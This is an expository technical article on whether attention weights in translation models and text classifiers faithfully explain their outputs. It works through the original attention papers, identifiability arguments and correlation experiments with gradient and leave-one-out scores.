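# Attention in classification and in sequence-to-sequence models: do the weights show what drove the output?

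## How attention came from translation to classification, and what a faithful explanation is

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted sum. In a network that processes language, each vector stands for one position in a text, usually a word. Each position gets a non-negative attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set of weights for one output is called an attention distribution. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the method for machine translation. Within two years, other researchers had added it to classifiers, networks that assign a text to one of a few categories, such as positive or negative reviews.

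Attention weights are easy to extract and print as a heatmap, with darker shading over the words that have more weight. The heatmap could mislead a reader who sees that a classifier labeled a film review negative, with most of the weight on "dull", and naturally takes "dull" for the reason. Reading the weights this way could also be wrong for classifiers but roughly right for translation systems, because the two kinds of network compute and use the weights differently.

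### Translation: a new query for every word

In 2014 most neural translation systems were sequence-to-sequence models (which read one sequence and write another) built from two recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and updates a vector, its state, at each step. One network, the encoder, encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector. The other, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector one word at a time. The vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer.

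Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the fixed-length vector limited translation quality. One of their test sentences concerns a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The basic system, which relied on such a vector, translated the opening correctly, but its French version ends with the equivalent of "based on his state of health".

Their remedy was to keep a vector for every source position. The encoder runs over the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the two results at each position $j$ into a hidden state $h_j$. This vector carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position $j$. Before producing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder gives each hidden state a score, turns the scores into weights and adds up the weighted hidden states:

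$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The network learns $v$, $W$ and $U$ along with its other parameters. The softmax function in the second line makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. The context vector is $c_i$. The decoder's state just before it produces word $i$, $s_{i-1}$, serves as the query, the vector against which the model scores the hidden states. This state changes after every word, so the query and the whole attention distribution change too.

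In this example, the source phrase is "the red house" and the translation is "la maison rouge". The scores are invented, and each hidden state has two values instead of the real 2,000.

| Source word | Hidden state | Score for *maison* | Weight for *maison* | Score for *rouge* | Weight for *rouge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |
| red | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.844 |
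| house | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.114 |

For *maison*, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.718 and 20.086, which add up to 23.804. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The context vector is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1) = (2.57, 1.07), which lies near the hidden state of "house". At the next word, the source words' hidden states are the same, but the decoder's state is different. This changes the scores and moves the context vector to (0.38, 1.80), near the hidden state of "red".

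Attention greatly improved English-to-French translation in experiments by Bahdanau and colleagues. They measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the basic encoder-decoder scored 17.82 and the one with attention scored 26.75. The attention model also maintained its quality on sentences of 50 words or more, while the basic model's quality fell sharply.

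Attention, however, is only one of the paths from source to output. The probability of the next word depends on the context vector, the decoder's state and the previous word. The decoder's state retains traces of earlier context vectors, and its starting value comes from the encoder's backward pass, which has by then covered the entire source sentence. So a source word with almost no weight at step $i$ can still influence output word $i$.

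### Paired texts: the second text supplies the query

The first step towards classification still used something very like a decoder state. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) addressed textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair of sentences therefore requires a single decision among three classes.

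Their model has two LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory cell that helps them retain information over long stretches. One reads the premise. The other starts from the final memory of the first and reads the hypothesis, ending with a vector $h_N$. This vector is the query. The model scores every premise position against it, with nearly the same formula as in translation, and forms a weighted sum $r$ of the premise's hidden states. The classifier then works from a combination of the two:

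$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r + W^x h_N)$$

A second version, closer to translation, computes a separate attention distribution over the premise for each word of the hypothesis. Each weighted sum feeds into the next, and the last goes to the classifier. On a large collection of human-written sentence pairs, accuracy was 80.9% without attention, 82.3% with a single distribution and 83.5% with the word-by-word version.

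In the equation for $h^*$, the vector $h_N$ bypasses the weighted sum and goes straight to the classifier. Because the second LSTM began with the memory of the first, $h_N$ also carries information about the premise. While discussing their heatmaps, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave an early warning to interpret the weights with care, since the model does not have to rely on the weighted sum. When the two sentences were unrelated, they found the weight on function words such as articles, and they thought $h_N$ probably dominated the result in such cases.

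Other paired-text models have no bypass. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, used one in which separate encoders process the two texts and only the weighted sum over one of them reaches the classifier. The other text can then affect the answer only by shaping the weights. If the weights were fixed in advance, the classifier would receive the same vector for every hypothesis paired with a given premise. How much attention matters in a model therefore depends a good deal on how its parts are connected, not just on whether it takes paired texts.

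### Single texts: a learned query

A restaurant review comes with no second text and no half-written translation, so there is no obvious candidate for the query. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, put a trained vector in its place. For the hidden state $h_t$ of each word in a sentence they compute

$$u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t^\top u_w)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k^\top u_w)}, \qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

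Unlike the translation formula, this one has no term for the decoder's state, and it uses $u_w$, a learned query vector, in place of $v$. The vector starts with random values, training adjusts it, and afterwards it is the same for every sentence in every document. Yang and colleagues compare it to a fixed question, "what is the informative word". *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding* (2019) describes such a vector as a "super-word", an ideal combination of topics. The closer a word's vector is to this super-word, the more weight the word gets.

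Yang and colleagues call the learned query a "context vector", but Bahdanau and colleagues had already used that name for the weighted sum. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) point out this clash in their survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing*. From here on, "context vector" means the weighted sum.

The network is hierarchical because it applies the procedure twice. Attention over words produces a vector for each sentence, and attention over sentences, with its own learned query, produces a vector for the document. An average review in one of the Yelp datasets has 8.9 sentences, so the network computes about nine distributions over words and one over sentences to predict a single rating from 1 to 5. Most of the classifiers in the later debate are simpler and compute one distribution over the whole text.

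Yang and colleagues also ran their network with plain averages in place of attention, which is equivalent to setting the learned query to all zeros so that every position gets the same weight. Attention improved accuracy on all six datasets, but only slightly: from 67.0% to 68.2% on Yelp 2013, from 47.8% to 49.4% on film reviews with ten rating levels, and from 75.2% to 75.8% on sorting questions by topic. These gains are not directly comparable with the BLEU figures for translation, where the baseline used one fixed vector instead of an average of all hidden states. Still, they show that a document classifier can do nearly as well when every word has equal weight, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the weights.

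One formula covers all these designs. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) write the score of position $i$ as $v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q)$, where $q$ is the query. The designs differ in where the query comes from and in what surrounds the attention component. In a classifier of single texts, $q$ is either a trained parameter or absent.

| | Translation (Bahdanau and colleagues) | Paired texts (Rocktäschel and colleagues) | Single texts (Yang and colleagues) |
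|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The decoder's state, new for each output word | A vector for the hypothesis, new for each pair | A learned query, the same for every input |
| Attention distributions per input | One per output word | One, or one per word of the hypothesis | One per sentence and one over the sentences; a single one in simpler classifiers |
| Output space | 30,000 words at every step | 3 classes, once | 5 or 10 classes, once |
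| Other routes from input to output | The decoder's starting state and what it retains from earlier steps; the previous output word | The hypothesis vector, which also carries premise information | None around the weighted sum, but each hidden state already mixes in other words |

The entry in the lower right corner also applies to the other two columns. A heatmap shows each weight on a word, but the network applies it to a hidden state, which after a recurrent encoder may contain information from anywhere in the text. This is one of Bastings and Filippova's main objections to attention as an explanation. A weight measures how much the model uses a representation at one point in the computation, and other words may already have influenced that representation by then.

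The weighted sum also serves a different purpose in the two tasks. Galassi and colleagues describe attention in document classification as a way to compress the input, a kind of feature selection. In translation, the model compresses the input again at each step to suit the next word. A translation model that attended to the same input positions at every step would lose much of the benefit of attention.

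### How heatmaps came to be read as reasons

Bahdanau and colleagues included heatmaps in the paper that introduced attention. Each was a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and each cell was shaded by its weight. Most of the strong weights lay on the diagonal. An exception was "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", where the weight fell on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne". They wrote that the grids showed which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

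That is a claim about what produced the output. But a grid of this kind can also be read more modestly, as an alignment that matches words with their translations. Anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment, and researchers later compared the weights with alignments that people had drawn by hand.

Stronger language soon became common. *A Hierarchical Neural Autoencoder for Paragraphs and Documents* (2015), which describes a network that reconstructs long texts, presents attention as a way to consider which part of the input is "most responsible" for the decoder's current state. Yang and colleagues extended the idea to classifiers, writing that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) recommends hierarchical attention because, unlike black-box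 methods, it offers weights that give insight into the decision.

As evidence, Yang and colleagues showed heatmaps of reviews in which the weight fell on words like "delicious" and "terrible". In one positive review, the network gave little weight to the sentence "I don't even like scallops", which looks negative on its own. They also plotted word weights across a test set and found that the weight of "good" rose with the review's rating, while the weight of "bad" fell. The plots show that the weights respond to context, but not whether the predicted rating would have changed if the weight on "good" had been lower.

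A classifier's heatmap also cannot be checked against outside evidence the way a translation grid can, because there is no independent record of which words led the network to predict a four-star rating. Readers who see "delicious" shaded dark blue find the heatmap convincing because "delicious" would have been their own reason for that rating.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed half a dozen papers that had presented attention as a source of interpretability, and conceded in a footnote that one of the two of them had made a similar claim. They saw one assumption behind all of this work, that the words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) trace the later debate to that paper and a quick reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter.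 They add that most people who use attention this way want a local explanation, which explains one particular decision rather than how the model behaves in general.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which look right to people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

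Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that shows why asking users can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because they will learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement. Nor should it use human labels for the correct answer, because an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes.

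The same reasoning applies to networks whose designers call them interpretable by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that this claim needs proof, and they use attention as their example.

A heatmap, on their account, asserts that some parts of the input mattered more to the output than others, and researchers can put such an assertion under stress. Each way of doing so takes something for granted:

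- Deleting the words with the most weight, to see whether the output changes, presupposes that words contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that assumption.
- Looking for different explanations of the same decision presupposes that a model which gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons in a similar way each time.
- Training a second model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights presupposes that two models with the same predictions must reason alike.

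A faithful heatmap may still fail one of these tests if the test relies on a false assumption. This is one reason to use several methods before deciding whether a heatmap is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks. They allow that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Faithfulness could likewise differ between classifiers and translation systems.

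According to Bastings and Filippova, the first studies of attention as explanation used "explanation" in a narrow sense. An explanation points to the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and its typical user is a developer who wants to understand the model. A set of weights could meet this definition without showing how the words combined. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a practical test of faithfulness for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. Reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

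### Measuring change and agreement

Experiments on attention require measures of how much an output changed, how much two attention distributions differ, and how well two rankings of the same words agree. Jain and Wallace chose a measure for each, and much of the later work used the same ones.

Total variation distance (TVD) compares two output distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

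The TVD runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 1. If a classifier's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the TVD is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two attention distributions by way of their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

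The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and has a maximum of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when no word has weight in both. This maximum is the same for a tweet and a hospital record of two thousand words. The distributions for *maison* and *rouge* in the example above have a JSD of 0.31, a little under half the maximum, although the word with the most weight is different in each.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two orderings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that the two orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement, and is near 0 for unrelated orderings. If attention ranks three words as A, B, C and another method ranks them as A, C, B, the orderings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.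 Every pair counts equally, including pairs of words that hardly matter under either method. Most pairs in a long text are like this, so τ can be low even when the two methods agree on the few top-ranked words.

Jain and Wallace applied these measures to single-text classification, question answering and entailment. They left sequence-to-sequence tasks to future work, acknowledging that attention was perhaps most common there, because they believed that people cared about interpretability more often in classification than in translation. This is reasonable enough, since a doctor who gets an automatic diagnosis code will want reasons more urgently than a tourist who gets a translated menu. But it meant that researchers tested a method from translation mainly in recurrent text classifiers. Within the year, Vashishth and colleagues objected that results from single texts might not carry over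 to other tasks, partly because they held that attention with a learned query is only a gate, a filter on each word's vector. They added translation to the comparison.

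## What the mathematics allows: when many attention distributions give the same output

A heatmap shows one attention distribution, but the model might have given exactly the same output with many others. The number of such distributions depends mostly on the length of the text and the number of possible outputs, and a review classifier is very different from a translation system in both.

### Counting the free weights

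Most of the classifiers in the debate have a linear output layer. It multiplies the context vector by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for each of $K$ classes, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the context vector is itself a weighted sum, the logit for class $k$ is

$$o_k = w_k^\top c + b_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i \,(w_k^\top h_i) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are parameters of the output layer and $T$ is the number of positions. Each hidden state $h_i$ has a score $w_k^\top h_i$ for each class $k$, and attention takes a weighted average of those scores.

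If the hidden states are fixed, other weights give the same probabilities as long as they preserve the $K-1$ differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change a softmax. Each difference gives one linear equation in the $T$ weights, and the weights must also sum to 1. With $K$ equations and $T$ unknowns, the solutions generally form a set of dimension $T-K$. Softmax weights are all positive, so they can always change slightly in any direction within this set without becoming negative.

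When a model sorts a 179-word review into one of two classes, the set of attention distributions that give the same output has dimension 177. Someone could slightly change 177 of the weights independently, then set the last two to keep the prediction exactly the same. In the extreme case where every hidden state has the same scores, any distribution gives the same output.

A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 29,999 differences to preserve. They can't all be independent, because the context vector has only $d$ values, so the general formula is

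$$\text{free dimensions} = \max\bigl(0,\; T - 1 - \min(K-1,\, d)\bigr)$$

When a source sentence has 30 words and each hidden state has 2,000 values, the 30 hidden states are generally linearly independent, so no two attention distributions give the same context vector. If the output vocabulary also has more words than the context vector has values, different context vectors generally give different output probabilities, and only one attention distribution produces a given output.

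In paired-text classifiers, as in review classifiers, many attention distributions can give the same output. An entailment model has three classes, so the attention weights over a 14-word premise have 11 free dimensions. The query comes from a second text, but this doesn't change the count.

### Four words, two encoders

The dimension of the set shows that alternatives exist, but not how far the weights can move or how much a large move would matter. For example, a binary classifier might read the four-word text "dull film about trains". With two classes, each hidden state can be summarized by one number, $s_i$, which is its score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". Leaving out the constant $b$, the probability of "positive" is the logistic function of $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$.

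The model's own weights are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), mostly on "dull". The counterfactual weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), mostly on "trains".

| Scores of the four hidden states | Probability with the model's weights | Probability with the counterfactual weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| (−3, −2.8, −2.6, −2.8) | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

In the first row, only the hidden state at "dull" carries evidence. The weighted sum goes from 0.7 × (−4) = −2.8 to 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, and the probability rises a lot. In the second row, a recurrent encoder has spread the negative evidence over the whole text, so the hidden state at "trains" is nearly as negative as the one at "dull", and the sum only moves from −2.92 to −2.80. The word "dull" may be just as decisive here as in the first row, since the other scores could all be negative because of it, but the weight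 at its position no longer measures its influence.

In both rows, the weighted sum can change by at most the total variation distance between the two attention distributions, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest score. The distance is 0.6 in each row. The gap is 4 in the first row, which allows a change of up to 2.4, and 0.4 in the second, which allows up to 0.24. If a classifier's encoder makes all the hidden states alike, any change to the attention weights will therefore have little effect on the output.

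The number of free dimensions does not reflect this difference. With four words and two classes, both rows have two free dimensions. In the first row, every distribution that gives the same output puts exactly 0.7 on "dull", and only the division of the other 0.3 among three words that have no effect on the result can vary. In the second row, an exact match requires a weight on "dull" between 0.6 and 0.8. If a change of 0.02 in the probability is acceptable, however, any distribution will do, because even the most extreme ones give probabilities between 0.047 and 0.069.

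### Where the count stops being a guide

In translation too, many attention distributions can give nearly the same context vector, even when only one gives it exactly. If two source words have nearly the same hidden state, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes that vector.

Real decoders are also non-linear. The context vector passes through other layers before the output, and these can map different context vectors to the same result. A narrow layer is enough to do this. If everything has to pass through 20 units, the 30 attention weights for a 30-word source sentence are constrained by at most 20 independent equations and the requirement that they sum to one, which leaves at least nine free dimensions.

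Greedy decoding lets many more attention distributions give the same output, because it keeps only the most probable word and discards the probabilities. Suppose the top word has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2. Any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves the same word on top, so the weights that produce this word form a region of full dimension, $T-1$. Later words may still change, because the altered context vector also enters the decoder's state. A classifier's label can likewise stay the same when the weights change. In the first row of the table, the probability moves by 0.34 but stays below 0.5, so the label is "negative" both times. An experiment that records only labels or translated words will therefore make attention look less important than one that records probabilities.

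### Uniqueness in Transformers

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument for the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In a Transformer, every position has its own query and attends to the others, and each layer runs several attention components, called heads, in parallel. In the paper's terms, a head's attention weights are identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

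A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which it computes from the hidden states. In BERT, a Transformer text encoder that Google released in 2018, each value vector has 64 entries, so keeping the head's output the same takes at most 64 equations. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds another. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the weights therefore have at least $T-65$ free dimensions, which is 63 for 128 tokens. The count for a classifier is $T-K$, with $K-1$ in place of 64. It allows more alternatives because only the final probabilities have to stay the same, whereas Brunner and colleagues preserve everything the head passes on.

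They also proposed a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. Effective attention is the same as the raw weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. The correction can change what a heatmap seems to show. In BERT's middle layers, much of the raw attention goes to the marker that separates two sentences, and this peak disappears in effective attention.

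Effective weights can be negative, however, and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, offered a variant that does sum to 1 and claimed to prove that it is never negative. But if three positions have the values 1, 0 and −1 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their variant gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their point about classification is more useful. A favorable review may contain several passages that would each be enough for a favorable verdict, so it is not a defect if different weights lead to the same prediction by drawing on different passages.

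Another objection is that the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head could have computed them itself. This restriction is severe for a single-text classifier. If its learned query has 100 values and the rest of the network is fixed, changing the query can produce at most a 100-dimensional family of distributions for a 179-word review, and the model must use the same query for every other review.

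Considering all inputs together can remove the ambiguity. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied networks made only of attention layers with one head each. He proved that, apart from exceptional cases, the function from inputs to outputs determines the matrices each layer uses to compute its scores, and therefore the attention weights on every text. So even though many attention distributions may be compatible with a single output, only one way of assigning them fits the model's behavior across all inputs. In one of the exceptions, which resembles the second row of the table, a layer makes all the token vectors identical, so the scores in later layers have no effect and cannot be recovered from the outputs. Even when the vectors remain different, the scores in deeper layers can have effects too small to measure.

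### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Counting puts paired-text classifiers with review classifiers. Vashishth and colleagues drew the line elsewhere, between single texts and everything else, and supported it with a short proof. Their Proposition 4.1 holds that attention over a single text "can be interpreted as a gating unit". A gate multiplies each input by a number computed from that input:

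$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They get attention from this formula by letting $f$ return its input unchanged, letting $g$ be the usual attention score with a learned query, and replacing the sigmoid with a softmax. The reduction fails for paired texts and for generation because the weights also depend on the other text or on the decoder's state. They argue that it also fails for self-attention, where each token's weights are relative to another token. They conclude that the weights in single-text tasks "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

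Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax is a significant change, because a sigmoid gate depends only on its own word's score and a softmax weight depends on every word's score. If two words have attention scores of 2 and 0, the sigmoid gates are 0.88 and 0.50, and the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third word with a score of 2 leaves the first two gates unchanged, but the softmax weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Vashishth and colleagues could fairly reply that the ratio between the first two weights has not changed, so attention is still a gate followed by division by a common total. But that total, and so each weight, depends on the whole text.

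The larger gap in the argument is the step from calling attention a gate to concluding that it is not an explanation, because a gate can determine the output. In the first row of the four-word example, closing the gate at "dull" raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.40. The arithmetic is the same whether the query is a trained parameter or comes from a second text, since a query from a second text is also fixed for any one pair of texts.

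The proposition does capture something about behavior across inputs. A review classifier can learn that "dull" deserves weight in every review. In a paired-text model without a bypass, the second text acts only through the weights, so performance should fall more when the weights are altered. Vashishth and colleagues found much larger losses in such models. This is evidence that the model needs attention to get its answers right, but it doesn't show whether the top-weighted words in one heatmap produced one answer.

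### What the scores learn

When many attention distributions give the same output, it matters which one training arrives at. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied this using two scores for each word. The attention score $a_j$ is the input to the softmax. The polarity score $s_j$, which appeared in the four-word example, is positive for words that push towards a positive label and negative for words that push towards a negative one. Their main model has no encoder and uses word embeddings as the hidden states, so a word has the same two scores in every text.

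The output is the weighted average $s = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$, and a slight increase in one attention score changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j\,(s_j - s)$$

More attention to a word helps only if the word's polarity is further toward the correct label than the text's average. Training therefore favors strongly positive words in positive reviews and strongly negative words in negative ones. Sun and Lu concluded that words closely linked to one label should end up with higher attention scores than neutral words. They observed this on film reviews and newsgroup posts, as long as they chose a suitable scaling factor, a constant that divides all the attention scores.

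The pattern broke down when the factor was too large. Raising it from 10 to 100 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, gave positive words *lower* attention scores than neutral ones, but accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. Dividing by 100 makes the weights nearly equal, so the classifier works by averaging polarity scores, which were still excellent. A heatmap of the attention weights would not show the polarity scores this model relied on.

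Heatmaps can also mislead because a word's weight is relative to the other words in its text. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores. "Progress" had the highest score and so took the largest weight, although Sun and Lu classed it as neutral.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how attention relates to two kinds of score that people compute from a finished model. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding. LIME removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Their classifier is a one-layer Transformer. With a single head, and with $s_t$ again for the output layer's score of word $t$, their formulas come to

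$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\, W_k^\top q \right], \qquad \text{LIME}_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_{h,t} s_{h,t}\bigr)$$

The first term of the gradient is the effect of changing what the word contributes while its weight stays the same. The second term is the effect of changing the weight, and it contains the difference $s_t - s$, which also appears in Sun and Lu's analysis. The subscript $h$ in the LIME formula marks the weight and score of the placeholder that replaces a removed word.

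The attention weight $\alpha_t$ appears in both, which gives some reason to expect attention to agree with the other scores to some extent. But both also include the output layer, which a heatmap leaves out. A word with a large weight and a polarity score of zero contributes nothing to the weighted sum. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot separate evidence for the label from evidence against it. In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method ranked "questionable" high, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as counting against a positive verdict. Attention ranked "popular" first. They conclude that the other methods are more informative than attention. Their proofs support this for one layer without an encoder that mixes the words, and the LIME formula also assumes a long text in which no word occurs twice.

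More recent theorems describe where the weights end up after long training. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) defined the optimal tokens as those that separate the classes by the widest margin when attention selects them. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) also trained the embeddings in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. They assume that each text contains exactly one token that occurs with only one label, and that all its other tokens are equally common under both labels. After one training step, each embedding already reflects how unevenly its token is spread between the labels. If the learned query converges to a direction with further training, that direction gives the highest weight in each text to the token that occurs with only one label.

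This result is the most favorable for reading heatmaps as reasons for the output, but it holds only under strict conditions. Irrelevant tokens may share the top weight unless a further condition holds, and no real review has just one informative word. Still, when Wu and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models on IMDB and Yelp reviews, words that were split more unevenly between positive and negative reviews again got higher attention scores. Their theory deals only with how often words occur with each label, so it does not cover "not" reversing the meaning of "good".

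In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied what happens when several words are equally informative. Their simplified model has trainable value vectors and attention scores and a single target, which many attention distributions would fit equally well. They proved that training with the usual classification loss still drives all the weight onto one position, the one whose value vector happened to have a slight advantage at the random start. This happens because positions compete for weight in the softmax. They saw no such concentration with sigmoid gates, which is another reason not to treat softmax and sigmoid as interchangeable.

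Varre and colleagues built a dataset in which every token of a text reveals its label. Changing one well-chosen token often flipped the prediction of a softmax classifier with one layer and one head, though the effect faded as they added heads and layers. So in the small model, the heavily weighted token did drive the output. But a reader could not tell from its weight that the other tokens held the same information, or that a different random start might have favored one of them.

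This kind of concentration also reduces the freedom that the counting argument found. If all the weight is on the one word with the most extreme score, every other distribution gives a different probability, because moving any weight to another word makes the average less extreme. The counting argument gives a 179-word review 177 free dimensions, but a classifier trained until its attention was this concentrated would have almost none of them left.

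## Comparing attention in classifiers with gradient and deletion scores

If the words with the most attention weight drive a classifier's decision, other measures of importance should give roughly the same words high scores. The formulas for a one-layer Transformer gave some reason to expect this. Jain and Wallace tested for this agreement in recurrent networks, where the encoder combines information from different words before the model applies attention.

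### The correlation experiment

The comparison covers twelve datasets. Seven are for classifying single texts into two classes, and they include film reviews, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. Four are for question answering, and one is SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for textual entailment.

The main model is a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that process the text in opposite directions, followed by attention and a linear output layer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained models with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so its hidden states contain no information from neighboring words.

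They then gave every word in every test text two scores. The gradient score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's input, ignoring the sign. The leave-one-out score is the TVD between the outputs with and without the word:

$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t}\right|, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat{y}(x_{-t}),\, \hat{y}(x)\bigr)$$

The gradient score leaves out a word's effect on the attention weights, because Jain and Wallace held those weights fixed while taking the derivative. They reasoned that a heatmap shows a particular set of weights, so the score should measure how much each word matters given those weights. Leave-one-out scores include the effect on attention, because the model computes new weights for the shortened text.

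For each text, they calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each score, then averaged the results over the test set. Ranges in the table cover the separate figures for each class.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Texts where that τ is significant | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
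| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 31–48% | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN (question answering) | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 46–57% | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

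Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.39 means that attention and the gradient rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, they agree on about 55%. Taking the query from a second text did not in itself bring attention closer to the gradients. The SNLI model takes its query from the hypothesis, but its correlations are close to those for single film review sentences, and the question-answering model on CNN has lower correlations than either.

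The column on significance is easy to misread. A correlation is statistically significant if unrelated orderings would rarely produce one as large, and this depends on the length of the text. For two unrelated orderings of $n$ words, τ has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

At the usual 5% level, τ must reach about 0.33 to be significant in a 19-word sentence, but only about 0.05 in a 761-word news article. This is why the correlation is significant in 99% of the CNN articles even though it averages only 0.20. The average correlation in SST is nearly twice as high, but the correlation is significant in fewer than 60% of sentences.

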